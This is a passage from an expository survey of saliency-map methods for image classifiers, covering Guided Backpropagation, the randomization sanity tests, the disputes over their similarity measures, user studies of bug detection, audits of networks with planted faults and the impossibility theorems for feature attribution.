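which is almost at right angles to the patch. Guided Backpropagation drops the two negative signals and gets (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1), less than 20 degrees from the patch. With hundreds of filters the plain gradient stays random, while the Guided Backpropagation sum settles on the direction of the patch. The same happens at every position, so the overlapping patches rebuild the photograph.

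The DeconvNet ignores which ReLUs were on, so in this simple network it adds up filters from all around the circle and produces noise. Max pooling keeps the largest number in each neighbourhood, which usually comes from a filter with a positive response, so with pooling the DeconvNet also recovers the image, though never perfectly. This fits the trouble Springenberg and colleagues had with the DeconvNet on their network without pooling.

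For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offered an approximate argument and experiments, not a proof. They argued that trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the map looks like the photograph with its background removed. In one experiment, they kept the trained weights of most of the convolutional layers in VGG-16, a standard image network, and left the later layers random. The Guided Backpropagation map was almost the same as for the fully trained network. In another, they altered a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, but the network then classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps barely changed.

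Later papers found the problem in more methods. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested eight methods that alter the backward pass and found that seven produce maps that depend little on the network's later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference input. Several of the seven, including a popular version of LRP, pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix of non-negative numbers, and after many layers the signal points in nearly the same direction wherever it started. The basic LRP rule avoids this because it keeps negative contributions. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) extended the theorem about random networks to the positive-only version of LRP, under weaker assumptions about the weights.

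### Randomizing a network from the top down

After Nie and colleagues explained two methods, Adebayo and colleagues turned the comparison with a random network into a test that anyone could run on any method. They ran it mainly on Inception v3, an image network whose top five guesses included the right answer for 93.9% of test images. They divided the network into 17 blocks and replaced the weights with random numbers one block at a time, starting at the output, until no learned weights remained. They made a new map after each replacement.

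The order matters because the last layer turns the network's internal features into class scores, so randomizing it alone is enough to ruin the predictions. If the map stays the same after this first step, it cannot explain the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one block at a time and left the others trained, to find out which layers a map depends on. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

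In the lecture notes *Saliency Maps*, Sankaran (2026) describes these tests as negative controls. In a negative control, a laboratory runs its procedure on a sample known to be empty. If the result is the same as for the real sample, the procedure isn't detecting what it should.

### How to measure whether two maps are alike

The test needs a measure of similarity, and a dispute over the first version showed how much depends on the choice. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a short workshop paper, used the Spearman rank correlation on 200 images per dataset. This measure ranks the n pixels of each map by score and compares the ranks:

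ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a pixel's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0. They chose it because people use a saliency map mainly for its ranking of the pixels. But they took absolute values first.

Suppose a map of four pixels has the scores (4, −3, 2, −1) before randomization and (−4, −3, 2, 1) after it. With absolute values, both maps are (4, 3, 2, 1), so their rank correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the ranks differ by 3, 1, 1 and 1, the squared differences add up to 12, and the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

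Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, objected that comparing maps by the rank correlation of their absolute scores had made Integrated Gradients, which they had helped to invent, look insensitive to the weights. About 80% of the pixels in an MNIST image are black and so always score zero with a black baseline, and these shared zeros push the rank correlation towards 1. The correlation between the maps of trained and random networks fell to about 0.4 when they left out the black pixels, and to 0 when they instead kept the signs of the scores.

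The remaining 0.4 comes from the factor x − x′ in Integrated Gradients, which makes the image a part of every map. Sundararajan and Taly found that multiplying the same image of a digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives products with an average correlation of 0.42. They claimed only that the workshop results had not shown the method to be untrustworthy. They also agreed that the pictures need more care, since people look at pictures rather than correlations.

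The full paper therefore reports the rank correlation both with and without signs, and adds two measures designed for images. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. The other measure correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the directions of the edges in each small cell of a map. To calibrate the measures, Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient maps of 50 images with random noise, and all four measures were within 0.002 of zero. A high value is therefore not due to chance, but it may arise only because both maps come from the same photograph.

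### Which methods passed

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Their maps changed as the randomization moved down through the network.

Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In the paper's main example, a photograph of a junco (a small songbird), the bird's outline stayed sharp even after the test had randomized all of Inception v3's learned weights. Guided Grad-CAM gets its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation, so it was likely to fail too. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. On one X-ray, the Guided Backpropagation map of the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from that of a network with random weights. The map was in effect a processed copy of the X-ray, so it would not have helped a doctor check the network's reasoning.

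The first version of the paper stated that Guided Backpropagation did not depend on the weights at all. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected this. Randomizing the lowest layers does distort the map, though the map of a fully random network still looks very much like the input. The corrected result agrees with the earlier finding by Nie and colleagues that the early layers matter much more than the later ones.

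Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the summary suggests. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and never negative, and two such maps can easily get a high similarity score. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a smooth map from a medical image classifier that still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after randomization, where 1 means the same direction. Yet the highest-scoring tenths of the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, and chance would give 0.10.

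Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input fell in between. The bird remained recognizable after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the maps also scored as similar on SSIM, HOG and the rank correlation of absolute values. But when the signs were kept, the rank correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The signs therefore depended on the network, while much of what a person sees in the maps came from the photograph. To confirm this, Adebayo and colleagues multiplied an image by random numbers instead of the gradient. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially for MNIST digits, which have empty backgrounds.

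Sankaran reproduced the effect with Integrated Gradients on the image network ResNet-18, using a photograph of a cockatoo. The absolute rank correlation fell to 0.55 after the first randomization step and was still 0.51 after the last. Sankaran reasonably reads the initial fall as a sign that the map depends on the network, but a user who doesn't know about the floor could mistake 0.5 for moderate agreement. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies the test to a weather-forecasting network and measures how similar the maps of the trained and random networks are to the input, as well as to each other.

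### Shuffled labels

Nobody would deploy a network with random weights. The data randomization test instead uses a trained network that has learned the wrong thing. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST, trained networks to memorize them, and compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

A medical example shows their reason for the test. Suppose someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, trains a network on them, and gets the same saliency maps as from a network trained on the correct diagnoses. Then the maps can't have explained anything about how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

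The plain gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input again kept the shape of the digit but changed the signs of the scores. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Someone who saw only the map from the network trained on shuffled labels would probably have found it convincing.

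The label test is harder to interpret than the first. An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the features that help a network memorize an image may be the same ones that help classify it, in which case a correct map would change little. The reviewer still expected some difference, but also wanted results on photographs because MNIST images are so unusual. The published test covers only MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

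### Why a random filter draws edges

It may seem odd that a network with random weights should give a map with any recognizable shape. Adebayo and colleagues traced this to convolution with a very small example. Their network slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image x, applies a ReLU, and adds up the results:

f(x) = Σ ReLU((w∗x)_ij), summed over all positions i, j.

Let a_ij be 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. Each pixel away from the border contributes to nine filter outputs, once through each of the nine weights. Its derivative is the sum of the weights for those outputs that are on:

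∂f/∂x_ij = Σ w_km · a_(i+k, j+m), summed over k, m = −1, 0, 1.

This formula depends on the on/off pattern of the ReLUs around the pixel and does not include the pixel's brightness. Where the image is uniform, the filter gives the same output everywhere, so the ReLUs are all on or all off and the derivative is constant. At an edge, some ReLUs can be on and others off, which makes the derivative jump.

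A single row of pixels and a filter with three weights show the same thing. The row has a bright half and a dark half, and the brightness continues unchanged beyond both ends:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of the filter (−1, 3, −1) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient map with this filter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
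| Output of the filter (1, −3, 1) | −5 | −5 | −5 | −9 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Gradient map with this filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two filters have exactly opposite weights, but both maps mark the edge between the bright and dark halves and are flat elsewhere. A filter whose weights all have the same sign would give a flat map, because its ReLUs would be on everywhere or off everywhere, but only about one in 256 random 3 × 3 filters has such weights.

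However, the gradient is correct here, because this network responds to edges and so edges belong in its map, as a reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out. The derivation explains why maps of different networks look alike to a person, but it doesn't show that the gradient method ignores the network. Adebayo and colleagues said only that the same reasoning "perhaps" holds for many layers.

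Random convolutional networks preserve a lot of information about an image. The workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues cites an experiment by Alain and Bengio in which a linear classifier, used as a probe, recognized MNIST digits from the activations of an untrained network with an error rate of only 2%.

The paper's best-known figure shows saliency maps next to the output of an ordinary edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no network and no training data, so it would fail both randomization tests. Yet its output looks strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to it by SSIM, and they also changed least under randomization. Edges often lie on the object the network has identified, so a person who expects an explanation will easily mistake them for one.

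A saliency map's resemblance to an edge detector's output proves little by itself, because networks do rely on edges and a faithful map may contain many of them. The evidence against Guided Backpropagation comes from the randomization tests. The resemblance explains why nobody had noticed the problem by looking at the maps.

### What a failure rules out

Adebayo and colleagues state the logic in terms of invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave a method's output the same. Every method has some, but a method is unsuitable for a task if its output stays the same when something the explanation must depend on changes. For example, an engineer debugging a network needs maps that depend on its weights. If a method's maps stay the same when those weights are randomized, it is no use for debugging, even if it does well on other tests. It might still suit someone who wants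 to know what the architecture alone does to an image.

The shift test applies the same logic in reverse. The network's behaviour stays the same, so a method fails if its map changes. Guided Backpropagation passes this test but fails the randomization tests.

Passing the randomization tests is much weaker evidence about a saliency method than failing them. A program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and output the resulting noise as a saliency map. Any change in the weights would give a completely different map, so the program would pass both tests even though its maps explain nothing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Adebayo and colleagues hoped their work would be a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

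Even calling a result a failure requires some judgement, because the paper set no threshold for how much a map must change. Yona and Greenfeld later disputed how much its experiments had established. The tests still came into wider use, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists both parameter randomization and invariance to shifts among its metrics.

The main results of Adebayo and colleagues cover only methods that use gradients. After a reviewer complained, they added an appendix with DeepLIFT, a version of LRP and one perturbation method, the learned masks of Fong and Vedaldi. They did not test occlusion, LIME or SHAP. Perturbation methods build their maps from the network's outputs, so one would expect random weights to change the maps, but this has to be checked for each method. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares masks from trained and fully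 random networks on 100 photographs and finds that the selected regions share only 4% of their combined area. But *qZACH-ViT* tests RISE, which hides random parts of an image and records the effect, and reports a cosine similarity of nearly 1 between the maps from before and after randomization, although the ranking of the image regions deteriorated.

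## 2019 to 2025: Disputes over the tests, and trials of whether maps find faults

In the randomization tests, similar maps for a trained network and a random one counted against a saliency method. From 2019 on, critics pointed out that even a good method can produce similar maps for the two networks, and a bad one can produce different maps. Other researchers instead studied whether maps help people notice that a network is faulty.

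### When similar maps are correct

An MNIST image is a digit on a black background, so even a network with random weights responds mainly to the digit. A correct map for that network may therefore look much like a correct map for a trained network, which will probably also highlight the digit. The similarity would not mean that the method is faulty.

Yona and Greenfeld worked this objection out in the language of causal inference. The saliency map depends on the image and on the model. Both of these depend on the task, meaning a collection of images and a rule for labeling them, because the task determines what the trained model learns and also which images the tester uses. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder. To isolate the model's effect on the map, one has to compare maps separately for every task that the image could belong to, and then average:

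Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] · Pr(T = t | X = x),

where S is the map, M_t the model trained on task t and M′ the random model. The 2018 test looked at a single term of this sum, the one for the ordinary task of naming the object. That term can be near zero while others are not.

To show this, Yona and Greenfeld deleted the bottom half of a random half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. On whole digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network. In another experiment, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy, and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first and the added shape for the second. They also joined photographs in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon,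 and labelled each pair according to only one of the two. The map covered only the espresso for a network that got 77% of the pairs right, but both photographs for a random network.

So Guided Backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned, at least when the task requires a trained network to use parts of the input that a random one would not. The evidence consists of example maps, though, and it compares whole networks, so it is compatible with the earlier finding by Nie and colleagues that the method depends mostly on the early layers. The objection also does little to help a doctor with one task and one network. If the correct map would look the same for an untrained network, the doctor can't use it to tell whether this network has learned anything, however good the method is.

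Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation or vice versa, because both pass on their tasks.

### The same map under different measures

In 2018, Integrated Gradients neither clearly passed nor clearly failed the randomization test, partly because of the factor x − x′ in its formula. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran the test with and without this factor. Without it, the maps of an Inception network looked random from the third randomization step on, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the original maps was about half as high as with the factor. Rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero for both versions as soon as the last layer had random weights.

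The results also depend on the type of data. The team repeated the experiment with BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative sentences. BERT represents each token as a long vector, so they summed the scores along each vector to get one score per token for a readable map. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled, leaving hardly any of the input's structure. After randomization, the maps had a typical cosine similarity of about zero to the originals, with or without the factor. The trouble with Integrated Gradients in 2018 therefore came in large part from testing it on photographs and digits.

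Randomizing the weights can also introduce numerical error. Integrated Gradients is approximated in steps, and the approximation is poor if the network's output jumps between them. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured the error with a generalization of the completeness axiom and found that it rose from 2.8 for the trained network to more than 12 million after three randomization steps. Some of the change that testers attribute to the method may therefore be numerical error, and the size of that error depends on how they draw the random weights.

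### Why noise scores well

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a contradiction between two kinds of test. On 1,000 photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with blurred copies and recorded how far the class score fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP were much better at finding influential regions than the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and Integrated Gradients. Yet Guided Backpropagation did worse than those three under randomization. (Most of the team had also worked on LRP.)

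One cause is the similarity measure. In each small window of two maps A and B, SSIM contains the term

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the scores, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Let both variances be 1 and C be 0.01. If the covariance is 0.8, the term is 1.61/2.01 = 0.80. If the covariance is zero, it is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. A program that produces fresh random noise for every network has zero covariance, so it gets a nearly perfect result. The gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise statistically, and Binder and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate a method's response to the new weights from the noise in its maps.

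The other cause is the order of randomization, which starts from the output and so leaves the lower layers trained for most of the test. During the test, the network is g(φ(x)), where φ is the layers that are still trained and g is the random ones above them. If φ does not respond to a pixel, the network can't respond to it either, whatever g is, so a faithful map has to give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. When the team randomized everything above layer 12 of VGG-16, the LRP maps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish, and still ignored the surface of a lake and the grass.

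Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a random neuron adds up two groups with the same number of activations, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times as large as any in the weak group. A theorem in the paper shows that there is at most about a 3% chance that the strong group's contribution is positive and the weak group's is larger. Many networks also have skip connections, which pass a layer's input on unchanged alongside its output. Randomizing one layer near the top of such a network, ResNet-34, left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

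The blurring experiment is weaker support for Guided Backpropagation than it seems, because blurring removes edges and a simple edge detector might also do well. But the analysis of the randomization test doesn't depend on that experiment. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

### A method designed to pass

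Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, took the tests as a target. Ordinary methods compute a map for the chosen class and ignore the others. Gupta and Arora compute a gradient-times-input map for every class and let the classes compete for each pixel. The chosen class keeps a positive score only if no other class gives that pixel a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. All remaining pixels are set to zero. With "dog" as the chosen class:

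| Pixel | Dog | Cat | Car | Score in the final map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | −1 | 2 | −3 |

Mahendran and Vedaldi had shown in 2016 that gradient maps for different classes are nearly the same. Competition addresses this weakness by removing what the maps share.

Competition between classes also guarantees a good test result. In a random network, every class is equally likely to give a pixel its highest score. With 1,000 classes, the chosen class does so for about one pixel in a thousand, so the map is almost blank. Gupta and Arora saw this when they randomized any layer of VGG-19, whereas ordinary gradient-times-input maps still showed the bird in the photograph. Competition also removed the outline of a 3 from the map for a network trained on shuffled MNIST labels.

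A blank map is sensible for a random network, but it doesn't show whether the pixels that survive in a trained network's map are the right ones. Those pixels keep the same gradient-times-input scores as before. Gupta and Arora argued on theoretical grounds that competition preserves much of the relevant information, and they judged the new maps comparable in quality to the old ones. They also called for subtler tests that disrupt the network less.

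### Repairing the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the parameter randomization test. Their first version randomizes the network from the bottom up. To reduce the effect of noise in the maps, it also averages the maps from 50 noisy copies of the image before making comparisons. Gradient methods lost the most under this version. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore accounts for some, but not most, of the apparent differences between methods.

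The second version drops similarity altogether. It assumes that a fully random network should have a more disorderly map than a trained one, and measures disorder by entropy. The program sorts a map's scores into bins and computes

ξ = −Σ p_i log p_i,

where p_i is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase, (ξ_random − ξ_trained)/ξ_trained. If the trained network's scores fall half in one bin and half in another, the entropy is log 2. If the random network's scores spread evenly over four bins, it is log 4, which is twice as much, so the result is 1. A method that always returns noise gains nothing here, because its entropy is the same both times.

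On this measure, Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 order. None of the ten methods was best throughout. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad scored slightly worse than a map of random numbers. Hedström and colleagues also checked whether the tests' results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test and the two repaired ones all scored between 0.52 and 0.74. The repaired tests usually did better than the original, but the differences were often within the margin of error.

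### What is left of the 2018 verdicts

Adebayo and colleagues wrote in their 2018 abstract that some saliency methods are independent of both the model and the data. This claim was too strong. Every method that Hedström and colleagues tested changed to some degree when they randomized the network, and Guided Backpropagation can find the right object on tasks that distinguish trained networks from random ones. The ranking of methods has not held up either, since it changes with the measure, the task and the order of randomization.

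The more specific finding about later layers has held up. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, randomized VGG-16 starting from the top layers. They found that the maps from six methods with a modified backward pass, including Guided Backpropagation, the DeconvNet and one version of LRP, barely changed when the higher layers were randomized. A map that stays almost unchanged after the class scores have become random is not explaining those scores, although Binder and colleagues explain why a faithful map should keep some of its structure. The critics do not dispute the principle behind the test, that an explanation of a network must depend on the network.

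### What is known about occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Most of this argument concerned gradient methods. Maps from perturbation methods should change when the model's weights change, and the available tests mostly confirm this. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability (2020)* reports that learned masks became less similar as more layers of the classifier were randomized. The masks also passed a test in which the researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left. If the masks mark the right pixels, the new classifiers should be much less accurate.

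In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues ran a related experiment on LIME and KernelSHAP, the general-purpose approximation to SHAP. They made maps of Fashion MNIST images for a network trained on such images, and then for networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. The rank correlations between the first map and the other three, in that order, were −0.01, 0.18 and 0.005 for LIME, 0.03, 0.07 and −0.05 for KernelSHAP, and 0.51, 0.08 and 0.25 for Guided Backpropagation. The pixel rankings of LIME and KernelSHAP therefore depend heavily on the network. Because the experiment swapped whole networks, it can't show which layers matter. The maps also remained more alike as pictures than in their pixel rankings, with structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.38 and 0.72.

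Part of that resemblance can come from choices made before anyone queries the network. For photographs, LIME usually starts by using a segmentation program to divide the image into patches of similar colour. It then hides patches, queries the network and gives each patch one score. With a random network the scores are meaningless, but the borders of the patches still follow the outline of the bird. If a wing happens to get the highest score, the user sees a neatly outlined wing.

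The replacement value also affects the maps. Replacing a pixel with black changes nothing if the pixel is already black, so occlusion and SHAP maps of an MNIST image that use a black replacement are confined to the neighbourhood of the digit, whatever the network. The same is true of Integrated Gradients maps with a black baseline. A randomization test of these methods should therefore compare the scores at the patches or pixels where they can vary, as well as how the maps look.

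### Can people find bugs with saliency maps?

A method may depend on the network and still be useless to the person looking at the map. The 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested this by creating faulty networks and checking whether the maps revealed the faults.

To create the first fault, a shortcut, the team pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified 97% of empty skies and forests as the corresponding animal. Maps from 15 methods highlighted the background. Compared with an ideal map that marks only the background, maps from 13 of the methods had an SSIM between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two methods, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.1 but did well against a less strict standard.

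For the second fault, the team flipped 10% of the training labels. They compared the maps of a mislabeled image with maps of the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would be little help to a person looking for mislabeled examples.

Then 54 people played the part of quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend the network for sale. The median ratings were:

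| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the network trained on wrong labels and the one with a randomized top layer, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. For the network that used the background shortcut, the map was the useful clue. Most participants noticed that it did not highlight what they expected, yet their ratings varied widely and some still recommended the network. People judging a less familiar subject than dogs would have more trouble spotting wrong predictions and might rely more on the maps.

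### Shortcuts nobody has warned about

The sky behind the birds was an obvious shortcut, but in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts that the user doesn't know to look for. Using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, they planted a signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of a single class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to images of other classes changed the prediction to the signal's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

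Maps can help a user who already suspects the tag and looks at an image that contains it. On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty network's gradient maps scored 0.65 in similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But the maps of the normal network, which ignores the tag, scored 0.56. On the dog photographs, the normal network's maps scored higher than the faulty network's, 0.76 to 0.71. A user who sees the tag highlighted can therefore easily conclude, wrongly, that the network relies on it. Of the methods, Guided Backpropagation showed the tag most clearly when the network relied on it, scoring 0.81 on hand X-rays, but it also had the highest score on those X-rays, 0.61, when the network ignored the tag.

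None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur, even to someone who knew about it. The maps also gave no clear sign of a problem when the images contained no planted signal, which is the situation of a user who doesn't know that hospital tags matter.

The team then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or the results of TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. A control group saw only predictions. The researchers told half the participants about possible spurious signals. On the same scale from 1 to 5, the median recommendations were:

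| Shown to participants | Normal network, not told | Normal network, told | Faulty network, not told | Faulty network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

SmoothGrad made people somewhat more doubtful about the faulty network than predictions alone did, but not enough to reject it. Only those who had both the warning and TCAV rejected it. Like a probe, TCAV fits a linear classifier to activations to find the direction of a concept. It helped here because someone had already named the right concept.

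*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS) (2022)* is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and it proposes a measure meant to compare all kinds of explanation on this task. Even if the maps of faulty and normal networks differ measurably, people would still have to notice and understand the difference.

### Networks with planted faults

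Even two normal networks have somewhat different maps if their training started from different random weights. A difference between a suspicious network and a normal one means little until we know how large this ordinary variation is. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built it into their measure. They trained 12 normal networks of the same type, ResNet-50, on ImageNet and collected 24 abnormal ones. For each image, they computed

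A = (average distance from the suspect's map to the normal maps) / (average distance between normal maps).

If the first average is 0.6 and the second 0.4, A is 1.5. A method detects a faulty network if the network's A, averaged over 50 ordinary test images, is higher than that of each of the 12 normal networks.

Ten of the abnormal networks came from unusual training procedures, such as adding noise to every training image, and most of these were visibly less accurate than normal. The methods detected nearly all of them. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six contained a backdoor, meaning that a small trigger pattern in an image makes the network misclassify it. Four had learned from training images with the class number printed in the corner, three had never seen one of the 1,000 classes, and one had trained on photographs with blurred faces. The number of networks detected was:

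| Method | Backdoor (of 6) | Printed number (of 4) | Missing class (of 3) | Blurred faces (of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Caricatures are synthetic images, not saliency maps, and show what a layer responds to in a photograph. Guided Backpropagation found more of these faults than any other saliency method, although it had failed the randomization tests in 2018. Those tests were a poor guide to performance on this task.

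Denain and Steinhardt also measured whether the score A could identify the images on which a faulty network misbehaves. For backdoors, all four saliency methods did this almost perfectly, with AUROCs between 0.94 and 1. But an auditor would need images that contain the trigger, which an attacker has no reason to supply. For the printed numbers, Grad-CAM was barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.55. Across all methods and faults, 54% of the AUROCs fell between 0.4 and 0.6.

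In a counteraudit, someone plants a known fault and checks whether the auditing tool finds it. Unlike the randomization tests, this tests the tool on the job it is meant to do, although a tool that finds planted faults may not find natural ones.

Medical trials used another standard, expert judgement. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists at marking where in an X-ray a condition was visible. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists, and Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small findings with complicated shapes. Such a result can mean that the map is wrong or that the network relied on something other than the disease. The distinction matters to an engineer, but not to a doctor who wants help finding a lesion.

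### A theorem about what the scores can reveal

These trials could have failed because the methods were badly tuned or the participants inexperienced. But Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that for some questions no amount of skill would help. Their theorem covers methods that are complete (the scores add up to the change from the baseline output) and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

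One feature is enough to see the problem. Let the input be x = 2 and the baseline 0, and take two models:

- f(x) = x
- g(x) = 3x up to x = 1, and 4 − x after that

Both f and g output 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness requires the feature's score to be 2 for each. But near x = 2, raising the feature raises the output of f and lowers that of g. A loan applicant, for example, can't tell from the score whether a higher value would help. Any rule for reading the score must treat both models the same way. If the rule answers "rising" with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, so across the two models it does no better than guessing.

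Conversely, changing f only near the baseline can change the score even though f stays the same near x = 2. A score of zero also does not mean that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who made this inference in a study of clinical trials, reading Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

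The theorem requires that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline puts some weight outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions with bends like that of g. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not, and for them the scores are a reliable guide. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for all networks, but it does not claim that every real network behaves like g. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, in which complete and linear methods again failed to identify the model's behaviour on average.

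The plain gradient avoids the problem for very small changes because it measures the slope at the input and does not depend on a baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question exactly and then running the model many times with the feature altered. In the example, evaluating g at 1.9 and 2.1 answers the user's question, though this approach takes more computation.

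### Use after the criticism

These methods stayed in use despite the criticism. Bilodeau and colleagues list applications of SHAP and Integrated Gradients in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and chemistry. Four years after the randomization tests, Denain and Steinhardt still counted Guided Backpropagation among five widely used techniques, and they ran it with the default settings of Captum, a standard software library. These examples don't show whether criticism slowed the growth in use. The tests also became popular, and by 2024 Hedström and colleagues described the parameter randomization test as widely used and influential in whether researchers accept a method.

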